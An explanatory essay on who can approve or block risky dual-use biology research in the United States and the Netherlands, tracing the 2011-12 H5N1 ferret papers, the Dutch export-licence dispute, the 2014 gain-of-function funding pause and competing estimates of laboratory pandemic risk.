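# Who decides whether dual-use biology research is safe enough, and what gives review bodies real power

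## Who can say no to a risky experiment

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results or materials to do serious harm. The term covers a good deal of ordinary biology. For example, finding out why a bacterium survives an antibiotic helps doctors choose a better drug, but it might also help someone make an infection harder to treat. Most such work carries little danger, and hardly anyone proposes to stop it. The dispute is over a small number of experiments, mainly on organisms that could cause an epidemic, and over who has the authority to refuse them.

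### What makes an experiment risky

Much of that dispute concerns gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Bacteria that make human insulin for people with diabetes are an uncontroversial example. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes gain-of-function research in *High Risk Research* (2026) as a broad area of science and points out that similar genetic changes often occur in nature. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a US federal advisory committee, proposed the name "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small subset that could produce a pathogen able to spread easily among people and make them very ill.

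That subset is hard to define. GAO's definition, which was wider than the NSABB's, included experiments on a self-spreading vaccine meant to rid African wildlife of Ebola. The experiments counted because they increased the infectiousness of another microbe that can infect humans, even though they did not make Ebola more likely to reach people. The category that matters for American scientists today is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has barred from federal funding since July.

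Dangerous organisms can cause harm through accidents or misuse. Biosafety is protection against accidents, such as a worker catching the infection or the organism escaping through a broken filter. Biosecurity is protection against misuse, such as somebody stealing a sample or following a published method to hurt people. An experiment can be safe in one sense but not the other. GAO cites researchers who in 2001 created a strain of mousepox that could defeat vaccines. Mousepox does not infect people, but the worry was that somebody would apply the same technique to smallpox.

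Containment means the equipment, building and working rules that keep an organism from accidentally escaping the laboratory. The standard US handbook grades it in four biosafety levels. At level 1, people work on an open bench with organisms that rarely harm a healthy adult. Level 2 is for common causes of disease such as salmonella. Level 3 adds controlled airflow for agents that infect people through the air, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Level 4 is for agents such as Ebola, which staff handle in sealed cabinets or while wearing full-body pressurised suits.

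A biosafety level describes the laboratory, while organisms are sorted separately into four risk groups, and the two need not match. Under a draft biosafety policy from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, the agency could let a laboratory handle a weakened form of a group 3 organism at a lower level than usual (*Request for Comment*, 2026). How often containment fails is fiercely disputed. Even perfect containment would do nothing about a dangerous result once it is published.

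### One proposal and the people who could stop it

Suppose a microbiologist at an American university wants to learn how a bacterium that commonly infects hospital patients becomes resistant to an antibiotic. This is ordinary, useful science, but several people could still stop it, each by withholding something different.

The first person who can say no is the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project and answers for it, who can drop the idea or choose a less risky version. Anyone who wants federal money must now also sign an attestation, a written statement on whether the project falls in a restricted category. Drug resistance is on the July policy's list of worrying outcomes, but a project counts as dangerous only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". So the person who most wants the project to go ahead makes the first judgement about its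 risk.

The university can also withhold permission. Its institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews work with engineered or hazardous organisms, checking the containment level, facilities and staff training. If the committee refuses, the work cannot start there. NIH officials also told GAO that their agency would not fund a proposal that the institution's own reviewers had not approved.

The committee's power depends on which projects the rules require it to review. According to NIH's (2026) comparison of its current requirements with its draft policy, the current requirements are a condition of NIH awards and apply to research with engineered genetic material. The committee must therefore review the project if the microbiologist plans to alter the bacterium's genes, but the rules may not require a review for a study of bacteria that became resistant on their own in patients. Some universities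 send such work to their committees anyway. The draft policy would close this gap by covering naturally occurring organisms that cause human disease.

The funder can withhold money. At NIH, outside scientists score the proposal on its merits, flag biological hazards and judge whether the plans for handling them are adequate. They can recommend that NIH refuse funding if the work could endanger the public. NIH staff then go through their own checklist. The office in the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that buys vaccines and drugs against biological threats told GAO that it does not fund gain-of-function research at all. Most university laboratories cannot carry out a project without funding. But a funder controls only its own budget, and a microbiologist who is turned down can take the same proposal to a foundation or a company.

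A national regulator can withhold legal approval, which is a much stronger power. The Federal Select Agent Program, which HHS and the Department of Agriculture run together, oversees a list of organisms and toxins that could severely threaten public, animal or plant health, including the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. *Restricted experiments* (2005), a section of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires the HHS Secretary's approval before any "individual or entity" deliberately gives a listed organism a drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make the disease harder to control. The applicant submits a written request with the supporting science and receives a written decision. The Secretary can revoke an approval if the laboratory breaks the rules.

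This requirement applies whoever funds the work, so private companies need approval just as universities do. Its weakness is that it covers only what is on the list. The microbiologist's hospital bacterium is not on it, so under this rule the regulator never hears of the project.

An export-control office has a say only if something crosses a border. It can withhold a licence to send certain organisms, equipment or technical knowledge abroad, and the July policy leaves those powers unchanged. If the microbiologist wanted to post a controlled strain to a colleague overseas, the office could refuse, but that would not stop the research at home.

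The journal is the last body that can say no, by withholding publication or asking the scientists to leave out details. The U.S. Government suggests only that editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual for manuscripts of this kind. By this point the experiment is over and the bacteria already exist, so a refusal can no longer prevent an accident. It may not do much against misuse either, because the scientists can post the paper online or try another journal.

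### Whose refusal counts

Most of the people in this chain are insiders. The investigator, the biosafety committee and the funder give internal sign-off, which is approval by the body that does the work or the agency that pays for it. Independent review is a decision or recommendation by people who do not do, host or fund the work. The regulator comes closest to providing this, but it can still have ties to the funder. For example, when NIH pays for a study that needs the HHS Secretary's approval, the Secretary also heads the department that NIH belongs to.

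Independent reviewers often lack the power to make binding decisions. Although a university committee can forbid an experiment on its own campus, it is internal to the university. The new federal review body that the July policy calls for has "independent" in its name, but it can only make a recommendation to the agency considering funding the research, and the agency may ignore it.

Reviewers can also approve work they should have stopped or stop work that should have gone ahead, and both mistakes are hard to spot from outside. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that their agency had not turned down a single pathogen project because of its risks. That could mean that reviewers approve everything, that the proposals were safe, or that the scientists fixed the problems before anyone voted, which is how the agency's committees are meant to work.

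False refusals are even harder to detect, because nobody can point to the vaccine a cancelled project would have produced. Microbiologists make this complaint about the July policy. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, quotes the professional society ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, as warning that the policy will "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". In the same report, an ASM officer argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead of prohibition.

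The weight that complaint deserves depends on what the research yields, and experts disagree about that. GAO interviewed eight experts about gain-of-function research of concern. Seven said it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but they split four to four on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an illness or outbreak that had definitively come from this research, though one of the eight experts held that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". Reviewers therefore have to weigh a disputed benefit against a harm that has no agreed example. The lack of an agreed example is a poor reason to be less cautious, because the first one could be a pandemic.

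### Five questions for every case

Review bodies differ in name, country and legal basis, but five questions cover most of what matters about them.

1. Who decides that a project must be reviewed? This step is called referral, and it comes before everything else, because a panel cannot refuse a project that it never sees. In the antibiotic study the investigator makes the first call. The university and the funder can correct it, provided they read the proposal closely enough to notice.

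2. By what standard do the reviewers judge it? A biosafety committee asks mainly whether the laboratory can hold the organism safely, and the honest answer may be yes for an experiment whose published results would help a terrorist. Other bodies weigh the risks against the benefits, or check whether the project falls inside a banned category. Two careful panels can reach opposite answers on the same proposal because they are answering different questions.

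3. Does the decision bind? If the funder may overrule the reviewers, much of their power lies in the embarrassment they can cause, and that requires somebody outside to know what they advised. GAO recommended in January 2026 that HHS publish the outcomes of its risk reviews. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

4. What happens to someone who ignores it? A university that breaks NIH's biosafety rules can lose its NIH funding, which is a frightening prospect for a place that lives on grants and no threat at all to a company that has none. A laboratory that breaks the select agent rules can lose its registration, and with it the right to keep the organisms.

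5. Who appoints and pays the reviewers? Universities choose their own biosafety committees. NIH's draft policy would require at least five members, two of them with no other tie to the institution, and would keep members from reviewing projects in which they take part. The university would still pick all of them.

In the United States, as of December 2026, the federal agency funding an experiment decides whether it goes ahead. Federal policy forbids agencies to fund dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, and the new review body can only make recommendations on possible cases. If an experiment has no federal funding, the institution doing the work decides, unless the experiment needs a regulator's approval, as some drug-resistance work on anthrax does.

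NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, keeps projects that may count as DGOF paused until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. The guidance was due in mid-November. About a week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still listed the NIH guidance as something to watch for.

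## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012: an advisory board and an export licence

The best-known dispute over dual-use research began at the end of that chain, with the journals. In 2011 two laboratories each made a strain of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier, who led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, sent his to *Nature*.

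H5N1 was devastating bird populations and had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, probably through direct contact with birds. It did not pass from person to person, and virologists did not know whether it could ever spread through the air among mammals. The experiments showed that it could spread this way among ferrets, which was alarming because ferrets are the usual laboratory stand-in for people in flu research. Health officials now had a reason to watch H5N1 more closely, but two laboratories also held viruses that might be able to start a pandemic.

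### What the earlier checks covered

The work had already passed many checks. NIH paid for it, so Fouchier had to follow American rules as well as Dutch ones. His laboratory upgraded its containment for the project, and inspectors from both countries visited. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) is an interview with Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who worked on the Dutch code of conduct for biosecurity. He said that nobody had ever told Fouchier he had broken a rule. Fouchier had even sat on the code's advisory board. Van der Bruggen explained that the code was meant to make scientists think about misuse and could not tell them whether a particular experiment was acceptable.

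Nearly all of this oversight was about containing the virus. No general rule required anyone to decide whether the virus was worth making, or what should happen to the results. In 2007 the NSABB had recommended a review process for worrying research, but the US government did not issue one until March 2012. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, concludes that the 2012 policy would have identified the H5N1 work at the proposal stage. The policy might not have stopped the work, because it left the weighing of risks and benefits to the agency considering whether to fund it.

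Referral came only after the experiments were over. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, in colourful language that caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials. The editors of *Science* sent his manuscript to NIH, which passed it to the NSABB in October.

### A board that could only advise

The NSABB grew out of earlier alarm over publication. In 2002, less than a year after the anthrax letter attacks in the United States, *Science* published a paper by researchers who had assembled live poliovirus in the laboratory. A congressman accused the journal of printing a blueprint for terrorists. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations*, describes growing pressure on editors to hold such papers back or have governments make the decision for them. In 2004 a report from the National Research Council, which advises the US government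 on science, listed the seven kinds of experiment with the most weapons potential, including making a pathogen spread more easily. The report also called for a standing national board, and the health department set up the NSABB that year.

According to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the board has up to 25 voting members, with backgrounds from microbiology to law enforcement and scientific publishing, and it takes up issues "at the request of the United States Government". It therefore cannot review a project on its own initiative. Its recommendations go to the director of NIH and the health secretary, who decide what to do with them. Epstein notes that the board had no legal authority to control the H5N1 articles or demand changes to them.

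In its first big case, in 2005, the board agreed to the publication of research on the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic. But in December 2011 its members unanimously recommended that both journals publish the H5N1 findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work. They wanted to warn health officials without giving instructions to would-be attackers.

The editors objected but held the papers back, though no law required them to. Bruce Alberts of *Science* said that many flu researchers needed the details to protect the public, and that no system existed for getting the details to them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. This voluntary pause was the only thing in the affair that halted any laboratory work.

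The World Health Organization (WHO) called a meeting in Geneva in February. The participants, mostly flu and public health experts, preferred full publication, but only after a review of safety and security. In a letter to their parliament on 7 March, printed in Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), Dutch ministers pointed out that no specialists in security or weapons proliferation had attended.

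The US health department then reconvened the NSABB on 29 and 30 March to review revised manuscripts. The members heard from Fouchier and Kawaoka, received a classified security briefing and saw unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild. They voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications.

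NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasoning on each side. Much of the split was over a factual question, whether the new viruses were both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority concluded from the revised manuscripts that they were not, while six members concluded from Fouchier's manuscript that his were. Enemark reports that none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died, which supports the majority, but ferrets are only an approximate model for people.

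The two sides also disagreed about the benefits of publishing. The majority thought the data could improve tracking of H5N1 in birds and people, and feared that countries where the virus circulates would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding useful information. The dissenters doubted that existing surveillance could spot a dangerous strain before it spread, even with the paper's data.

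The board had another reason to change its advice, which had little to do with the merits of either paper. Its December advice depended on giving the missing details privately to people who needed them. CTV News reported that export-control laws would have made this impossible once the papers had been redacted, and that one member said the board would have preferred to stick to its original advice. If so, some members voted for full publication because they opposed the only other option available.

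### The dissenters' complaint

Michael Osterholm, one of the six, thought the meeting itself was at fault. His letter to NIH leaked in April and was reported in CIDRAP News, which is published by the Minnesota centre he directs (*NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*, 2012). He wrote that NIH's choice of agenda and speakers was "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he added that he was not suggesting a sinister motive. He complained that the experts who told the board how hard the experiments would be to copy did the same kind of research themselves, and so had a stake in the answer. He also said that nobody from frontline H5N1 surveillance had spoken and that the security briefing was nearly useless. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said the letter raised valid points.

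Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, answered Osterholm point by point, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said she had sent members the draft agenda on 21 March and found no comments from him. She also said that officials from the WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented surveillance, that many members had told her the briefing was thorough, and that the NSABB's members were impartial experts.

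Patterson's reply about the agenda is good, but it does not solve the most serious problem. NIH had paid for the research, and NIH officials also chose what the board would hear about it. That could bias a meeting even if everyone acted in good faith. Inviting different people would not easily fix this, because the people who best understand how hard such an experiment is to repeat are mostly those who do such experiments.

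The US government accepted the board's advice, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May. Fouchier's paper could not be published yet because his government had intervened.

### A licence for a manuscript

According to van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, slides for a meeting of Biological Weapons Convention states, the American row took the Dutch government by surprise. Many officials wanted to block publication but had no law for doing so, and an export licence was the only instrument they could see.

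The licence requirement came from a European Union regulation on goods and technology with both civil and military uses, which is meant to stop the spread of weapons. The regulation lists highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses, and under it, emailing technical information out of the EU is an export. *Science* is an American journal, so the government told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send it his paper, although the journal had already had one version for months. Enemark writes that this had never happened before anywhere in Europe. The maximum penalty for sending the paper without a licence was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

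Fouchier at first said that he would not apply for an export licence because he did not need one (CIDRAP News, *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). He also argued that the government could not stop publication once *Science* had the paper, since the US constitution protects the journal's right to print it. In parliament, an opposition member moved to lift the "publication ban", and Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for exports, replied that there was no ban, only a document that needed a licence (Tweede Kamer, 2012). After a conference of scientists and security experts in The Hague, Fouchier applied under protest. Bleker granted the licence on 27 April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

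Erasmus Medical Center still wanted to know whether the government had been entitled to ask for an export licence application. It filed an objection and, when the government rejected it, went to court. The case depended on two exceptions in the regulation, one for information already in the public domain and one for "basic scientific research". Fouchier's lawyer argued that other scientists had already described the methods, and that the team only wanted to understand how flu spreads among mammals.

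On 20 September 2013 the District Court of Noord-Holland, in Haarlem, rejected both arguments. It held that the regulation's purpose was to prevent proliferation, so judges should read its exceptions narrowly. The court found that Fouchier's work went beyond known methods, and took *Science*'s willingness to publish it as a sign that it was new. The judges also thought that making an airborne H5N1 virus was a practical goal and therefore not basic research. They added that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, because a UN Security Council resolution obliges states to stop biological weapons from spreading.

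The Court of Appeal in Amsterdam set that ruling aside in the summer of 2015 (accounts date the judgment anywhere from 18 June to 15 July). It held that the lower court should never have heard the case, because Erasmus had received the licence it asked for and so had suffered no damage and had nothing left to sue over. The court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the licence requirement was lawful.

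Neither side had won, but both could accept the outcome. The Dutch government treated it as a vindication. Van der Bruggen thought that the old rule still applied in practice, and that a scientist could contest it only after being refused a licence or by not applying for one. In answers from October 2015, recorded in the papers of the Tweede Kamer, ministers still described duties under export-control law that researchers had to meet before publishing. Enemark thinks the legal question remains open, and calls this highly unsatisfactory when the penalties are so severe.

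### Who really decided

The experts had little power and the people with power had the wrong law, but the experts' advice still mattered. In *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, a letter of a few lines telling parliament that he had granted the licence, Bleker (2012) gives just two considerations: the NSABB's positive advice and the US government's decision to accept it. The ministry's longer public statement added freedom of research, health, safety and the views of other experts. Still, an American board's advisory vote had become a main ground for a binding Dutch decision, although neither the people of Rotterdam nor the Dutch parliament had any say over that board.

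The board was a weak safeguard, however, because its advice could be effective only when it favoured publication. Its December advice to withhold details needed reluctant editors to cooperate and somebody to build a system for sharing those details, and nobody was obliged to do either. Its March advice to publish was easy to follow because *Science* and *Nature* wanted to publish anyway.

The law was poorly suited to this research. It applied only to exports, so van der Bruggen thought that a paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, even though people all over the world could read it within minutes. It also depended on whether research was basic or applied, which has very little to do with danger, since the reason for making a virus doesn't change how infectious it is. Van der Bruggen noted that Fouchier called the work fundamental when arguing about the licence but at other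 times said it was meant to prevent bird flu or help find vaccines. Most importantly, the licence covered only the export of the virus or of information about it, and gave the government no say over whether anyone in Rotterdam could make the virus.

It did have two things that the NSABB lacked. It carried criminal penalties, and it applied whoever had paid for the research.

In November 2013, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences recommended bringing expertise into oversight through a small permanent board that scientists could consult from the funding stage onwards. The government declined in October 2014, saying that its export-control and biosecurity offices already had enough expertise. The academy objected that dual-use questions go well beyond exports and that neither office was independent, since both belonged to the government. Erasmus Magazine quoted the academy as saying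 that scientists faced "the same uncertainty as before."

### Is it too late by then?

The NSABB thought that review at publication came too late. In its March 2012 report, it urged the government to deal with dual-use problems early, rather than after the experiments, "let alone when a manuscript is ready for publication". The case for this is strong, because the board, like any body reviewing at the journal stage, met too late to prevent an accident. It also met too late to hide the most important fact, that the work could be done at all, which had been public since the Malta conference. Fouchier told the members in March that he already had a further result that was not in the manuscript, so the review was behind the research. A refusal also does the most damage at this stage, because the money is spent and the scientists' careers depend on the paper.

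Enemark makes the best case on the other side. A good paper gathers scattered information into one clear account, which can greatly reduce the time and skill an attacker needs, even if all the information was already available. Publication could also lead to accidents, because each laboratory that repeats the experiment from the published method is another place from which the virus could escape. Fouchier once estimated that he could share the findings with well over 100 organisations and perhaps 1,000 experts, whereas *Science* has hundreds of thousands of readers.

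Fouchier thought that the danger from misuse was small. He said that similar methods were already in print, and *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes him as arguing that terrorists had much easier options. Enemark cites research on weapons programmes which found that know-how and good management matter a great deal and are hard to pass on in writing. These are decent reasons to expect that few people could misuse the article. They do much less to answer the worry about accidents, since the laboratories most likely to repeat the work are competent ones.

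So controlling publication can slow the spread of a dangerous method, provided the people who need it can still get it. Enemark proposes a "permit for targeted export". The government would first let the journal's reviewers check the science. If the paper was sound but too risky to publish, the scientist would submit a list of named recipients, and the permit would cover only them. He presents this as an option the Dutch government lacked in 2012, when it had to choose between censorship and full publication.

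However, the ministers' letter of 7 March listed publication to a limited group among the options. It also disclosed that Bleker had already issued a licence, under strict conditions, for a small circle of health experts to discuss the details at the WHO meeting in Geneva. The Dutch had therefore already done a version of targeted sharing once, but they had no standing arrangement for it, and Patterson said that American discussions had concluded that one could not be set up quickly, if at all. Enemark's own version also has a weakness. He would also send the findings to every government in the Biological Weapons Convention, which would answer any suspicion of secret weapons work but give the method to any member state that was cheating.

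In February 2013 the US health department moved its own review to an earlier stage. Under its new framework for H5N1 proposals of this kind, a group above the funding agency had to approve a project before the agency could fund it. The framework set seven conditions, including that the researchers expected to share their results widely. The department was therefore not supposed to fund a project likely to end in another fight over withholding the details.

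## The 2014 funding pause and the attempt to put a number on risk

By 2013 the US health department had a procedure for deciding whether to fund bird flu experiments, but nobody had a good estimate of how likely such an experiment was to start a pandemic. Accidents at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014 made the lack of an estimate hard to ignore. In one, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) moved anthrax bacteria out of high containment because they wrongly thought the bacteria were harmless. In another, they sent out a flu sample without knowing that a dangerous bird flu virus had contaminated it. Neither of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but both showed that good laboratories can be wrong about what a sample contains.

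On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped releasing new money for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them through the air, and asked everyone else doing such work to stop voluntarily. SARS and MERS are potentially fatal diseases caused by coronaviruses. Scientists could still study naturally occurring viruses.

The pause was a temporary blanket refusal that stopped a class of work before anyone had weighed the projects in it. NIH was funding more than 250 projects on these viruses and identified 18 that might fall under the pause. The pause also affected work beyond those 18 projects. According to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), Ryan Ritterson, who worked on the government's risk assessment, told the board that many researchers had stopped work because they feared the pause might apply to them.

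The government asked the NSABB to advise on how to assess the risks and benefits, and then to recommend how officials should judge proposals. In May 2015, the board unanimously approved its *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research*. NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland, to carry out the assessment, and Michael Selgelid of Monash University in Australia to write a paper on the ethics. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, held two public meetings.

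NIH managed the inquiry, supervised both contractors and ran the NSABB's office, while also funding the research in question. The same conflict of interest had troubled Michael Osterholm in 2012. This time, the safeguard was that Gryphon's draft was public and the board debated it in front of critics.

### Deaths per laboratory-year

The best-known estimate came from outside the official process. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, of a health security centre in Baltimore, supported the pause and wanted to show that the risk could be calculated. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they multiplied the yearly chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads widely and by the number of people who would die.

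They estimated the chance of infection using reports from American laboratories that handle select agents. Between 2004 and 2010, level 3 laboratories had four infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year), or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. They checked this against the level 3 laboratories of NIH's own infectious disease institute, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about one for every 100 people working full-time for a year.

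For the chance of spread, they cited a computer simulation in which 10% to 20% of such infections escaped control, and simpler models that gave anything from 5% to 60%. Using the wider range:

- low end: 0.2% × 5% = 0.01% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year
- high end: 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%, which they rounded to 0.1%

To estimate deaths, they assumed the virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people, as past flu pandemics had, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The 60% is the death rate among known human cases of H5N1, and the 1% stands for a much weaker version of the same virus. These inputs give roughly 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The article has 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the low figure looks like a slip, because the final result fits 17 million but not 2 million.

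Multiplying the chance of a pandemic by the number of deaths it would cause gave an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million people per laboratory-year. This is an average, since in nearly every year nobody would die, and very rarely a vast number would. The NIH figures gave a higher toll, from 10,000 to over 10 million deaths per full-time worker per year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby offered these numbers for others to challenge and listed reasons they might be too high or too low. Most laboratories doing this work have better safeguards than an ordinary level 3 laboratory, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included level 2 and level 4 laboratories, so the true rate at level 3 was probably higher, and some countries have looser standards than the United States.

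### Once in 33 billion years

Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu paper had started the dispute, replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He objected that an average across American laboratories was a poor measure of the risk at his own in Rotterdam, where staff handled the virus only through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets. He started from the same American reports and then reduced the risk estimate by a factor for each safeguard.

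None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the starting rate at less than one infection in 70,000 person-years, counting everyone with permission to work with select agents. He divided this by 10 to account for the cabinets, protective equipment, training and a rule that staff handle animals in pairs. He then reduced the rate by 65% for vaccination, and reduced what remained by 80% for prompt treatment with an antiviral drug. The result was less than one infection in 10 million person-years, or one in a million years for the ten people with access to his laboratory.

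He then reduced the chance of spread, starting from the same 5% to 60%. He divided by 100 because a vaccinated, treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because the hospital would quarantine anyone who might have been exposed, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets and not to people. Multiplying everything together, he expected an infection to spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years, which he compared with the Earth's age of 5 billion years.

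| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | less than 0.0001% | 2,000-fold |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000-fold |
| Chance of both, per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | at most 1 in 33 billion | about 40 million-fold |

Most of the gap comes from the chance that an infection spreads, and nearly all of that difference comes from the two divisions by 100. Fouchier based one on studies of vaccines and antivirals, and the other on the number of people an adult normally meets in five days. He had no record of how often infected laboratory workers are actually caught in time. He thought the 60% fatality rate was unrealistic but did not calculate a death toll, so deaths do not contribute to the gap.

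Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed most of these steps. They argued that a record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with a true rate as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15%, which is hardly lower than the 0.2% they had used. They also argued that Fouchier had counted some safeguards twice, because many of the workers in the American data had already been vaccinated or treated. Based on clinical studies, they thought vaccination and antivirals would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

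Their best argument was that a single mistake can defeat all the safeguards, whereas multiplying the factors is correct only if each safeguard works regardless of whether the others have failed. In the CDC accidents, staff carried material out of high containment because they thought it was safe. After such a mistake, the airtight cabinets are irrelevant, and the people exposed next door are unvaccinated and do not know that they need treatment or quarantine. Even if such a mistake infected somebody only once in a million years, and the infection had a 5% chance of spreading, the risk would be more than 1,000 times Fouchier's highest figure.

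This makes 33 billion years not credible as an estimate of the total risk. It may be a fair estimate for one route, in which everyone notices the accident and follows the rules. Fouchier was right that safeguards like his deserve some credit. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed, but they wanted impartial assessors to decide how much.

Fouchier had once called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but he now argued that, despite the ferret results, it would probably spread poorly among people. His critics replied that this also weakened the case for making it. If only one in four ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to people, they reasoned, the risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate and still be very high, but health officials who used the experiments to identify threatening wild viruses would be wrong three times out of four. This is a good reply to the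 claim that the work improves surveillance. It answers less well Fouchier's other claim, that ferrets, like laboratory mice, can teach scientists how a process works in general.

### What the official assessment could measure

Gryphon had eight months for the analysis. Its staff modelled how an accident could lead to an infection, a local outbreak and then a pandemic, and ran the model many times with different inputs. In a 2016 presentation, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, the project's leader, Rocco Casagrande, explains that the aim was to compare modified viruses with the natural viruses that laboratories already handle.

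Gryphon judged that a flu virus that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any known natural strain. It judged every other combination of traits less risky than the natural 1918 flu virus. With bird flu, only better transmission among people raised the risk, because the natural virus spreads too poorly among them to cause a pandemic.

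Gryphon also found that theft or sabotage that secretly infected a member of the public would need to happen only once every 50 to 200 years to match the risk from accidents, because nobody would be watching that person for symptoms. Casagrande concluded that security deserved as much attention as safety. He also found that future flu papers would add little to the danger of misuse, since the worrying methods were already in print. Publishing the two H5N1 papers in 2012 had therefore removed part of the risk that Gryphon might otherwise have counted.

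When Gryphon assessed benefits, it found that some of the research had no good substitute. For example, making seasonal flu viruses grow better in the laboratory helps manufacturers produce vaccines, and adapting coronaviruses to animals lets scientists test treatments. Gryphon found few unique benefits from altering pandemic flu strains, and how much altering bird flu helps surveillance remained in dispute.

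In a draft of the NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), the board's working group pointed out a serious weakness in the comparative method. A small increase in a large risk may matter more than a tenfold increase in a tiny one. The result also depends on which natural virus is used for comparison. Gryphon compared modified pandemic flu with the 1918 virus and treated that virus's risk as acceptable because the government already allowed work on it. Almost any virus looks safe compared with the 1918 flu, and the permission to study it was never based on a calculation of its risk.

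NIH had wanted absolute numbers too. Ritterson and Casagrande explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017) why their firm could not supply them. Human error was the main source of risk, but the only measurements of it they found from the life sciences came from a study of bites to veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They took the rest from the aerospace and nuclear industries. The United States had no complete record of laboratory accidents and apparently no count of its high-containment laboratories.

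Gryphon did include one rough absolute estimate, for seasonal flu. Its staff knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories over 20 years, so they supposed that three had gone unreported, and calculated that a laboratory infection would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, then applied Gryphon's numbers to a bird flu virus able to spread through the air among mammals. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, calculated as follows:

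- three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is a 0.15% chance per laboratory-year
- a laboratory as careful as those that handle SARS has 3% of that risk, or 0.0045%
- about 0.4% of infections lead to a pandemic, which makes the chance about 1 in 5.6 million per laboratory-year
- a pandemic that infected a quarter of the world and killed 5% of those infected would cause about 90 million deaths

The expected toll is 16.4 deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz said that no committee protecting volunteers in medical research would approve a study expected to kill 16 people a year. He thought the true figure might be 50 times higher, because Gryphon had assumed that a local outbreak must come before a pandemic, while he believed that one infected worker could start a pandemic directly. That would raise the toll to 820 deaths, still below the bottom of the range from Lipsitch and Inglesby. They and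 Klotz all wanted to stop the bird flu experiments, but their estimates of the risk were very different.

### Three meanings of safe enough

Agreement on the numbers would not have settled whether the work should go ahead, because people mean different things by "safe enough".

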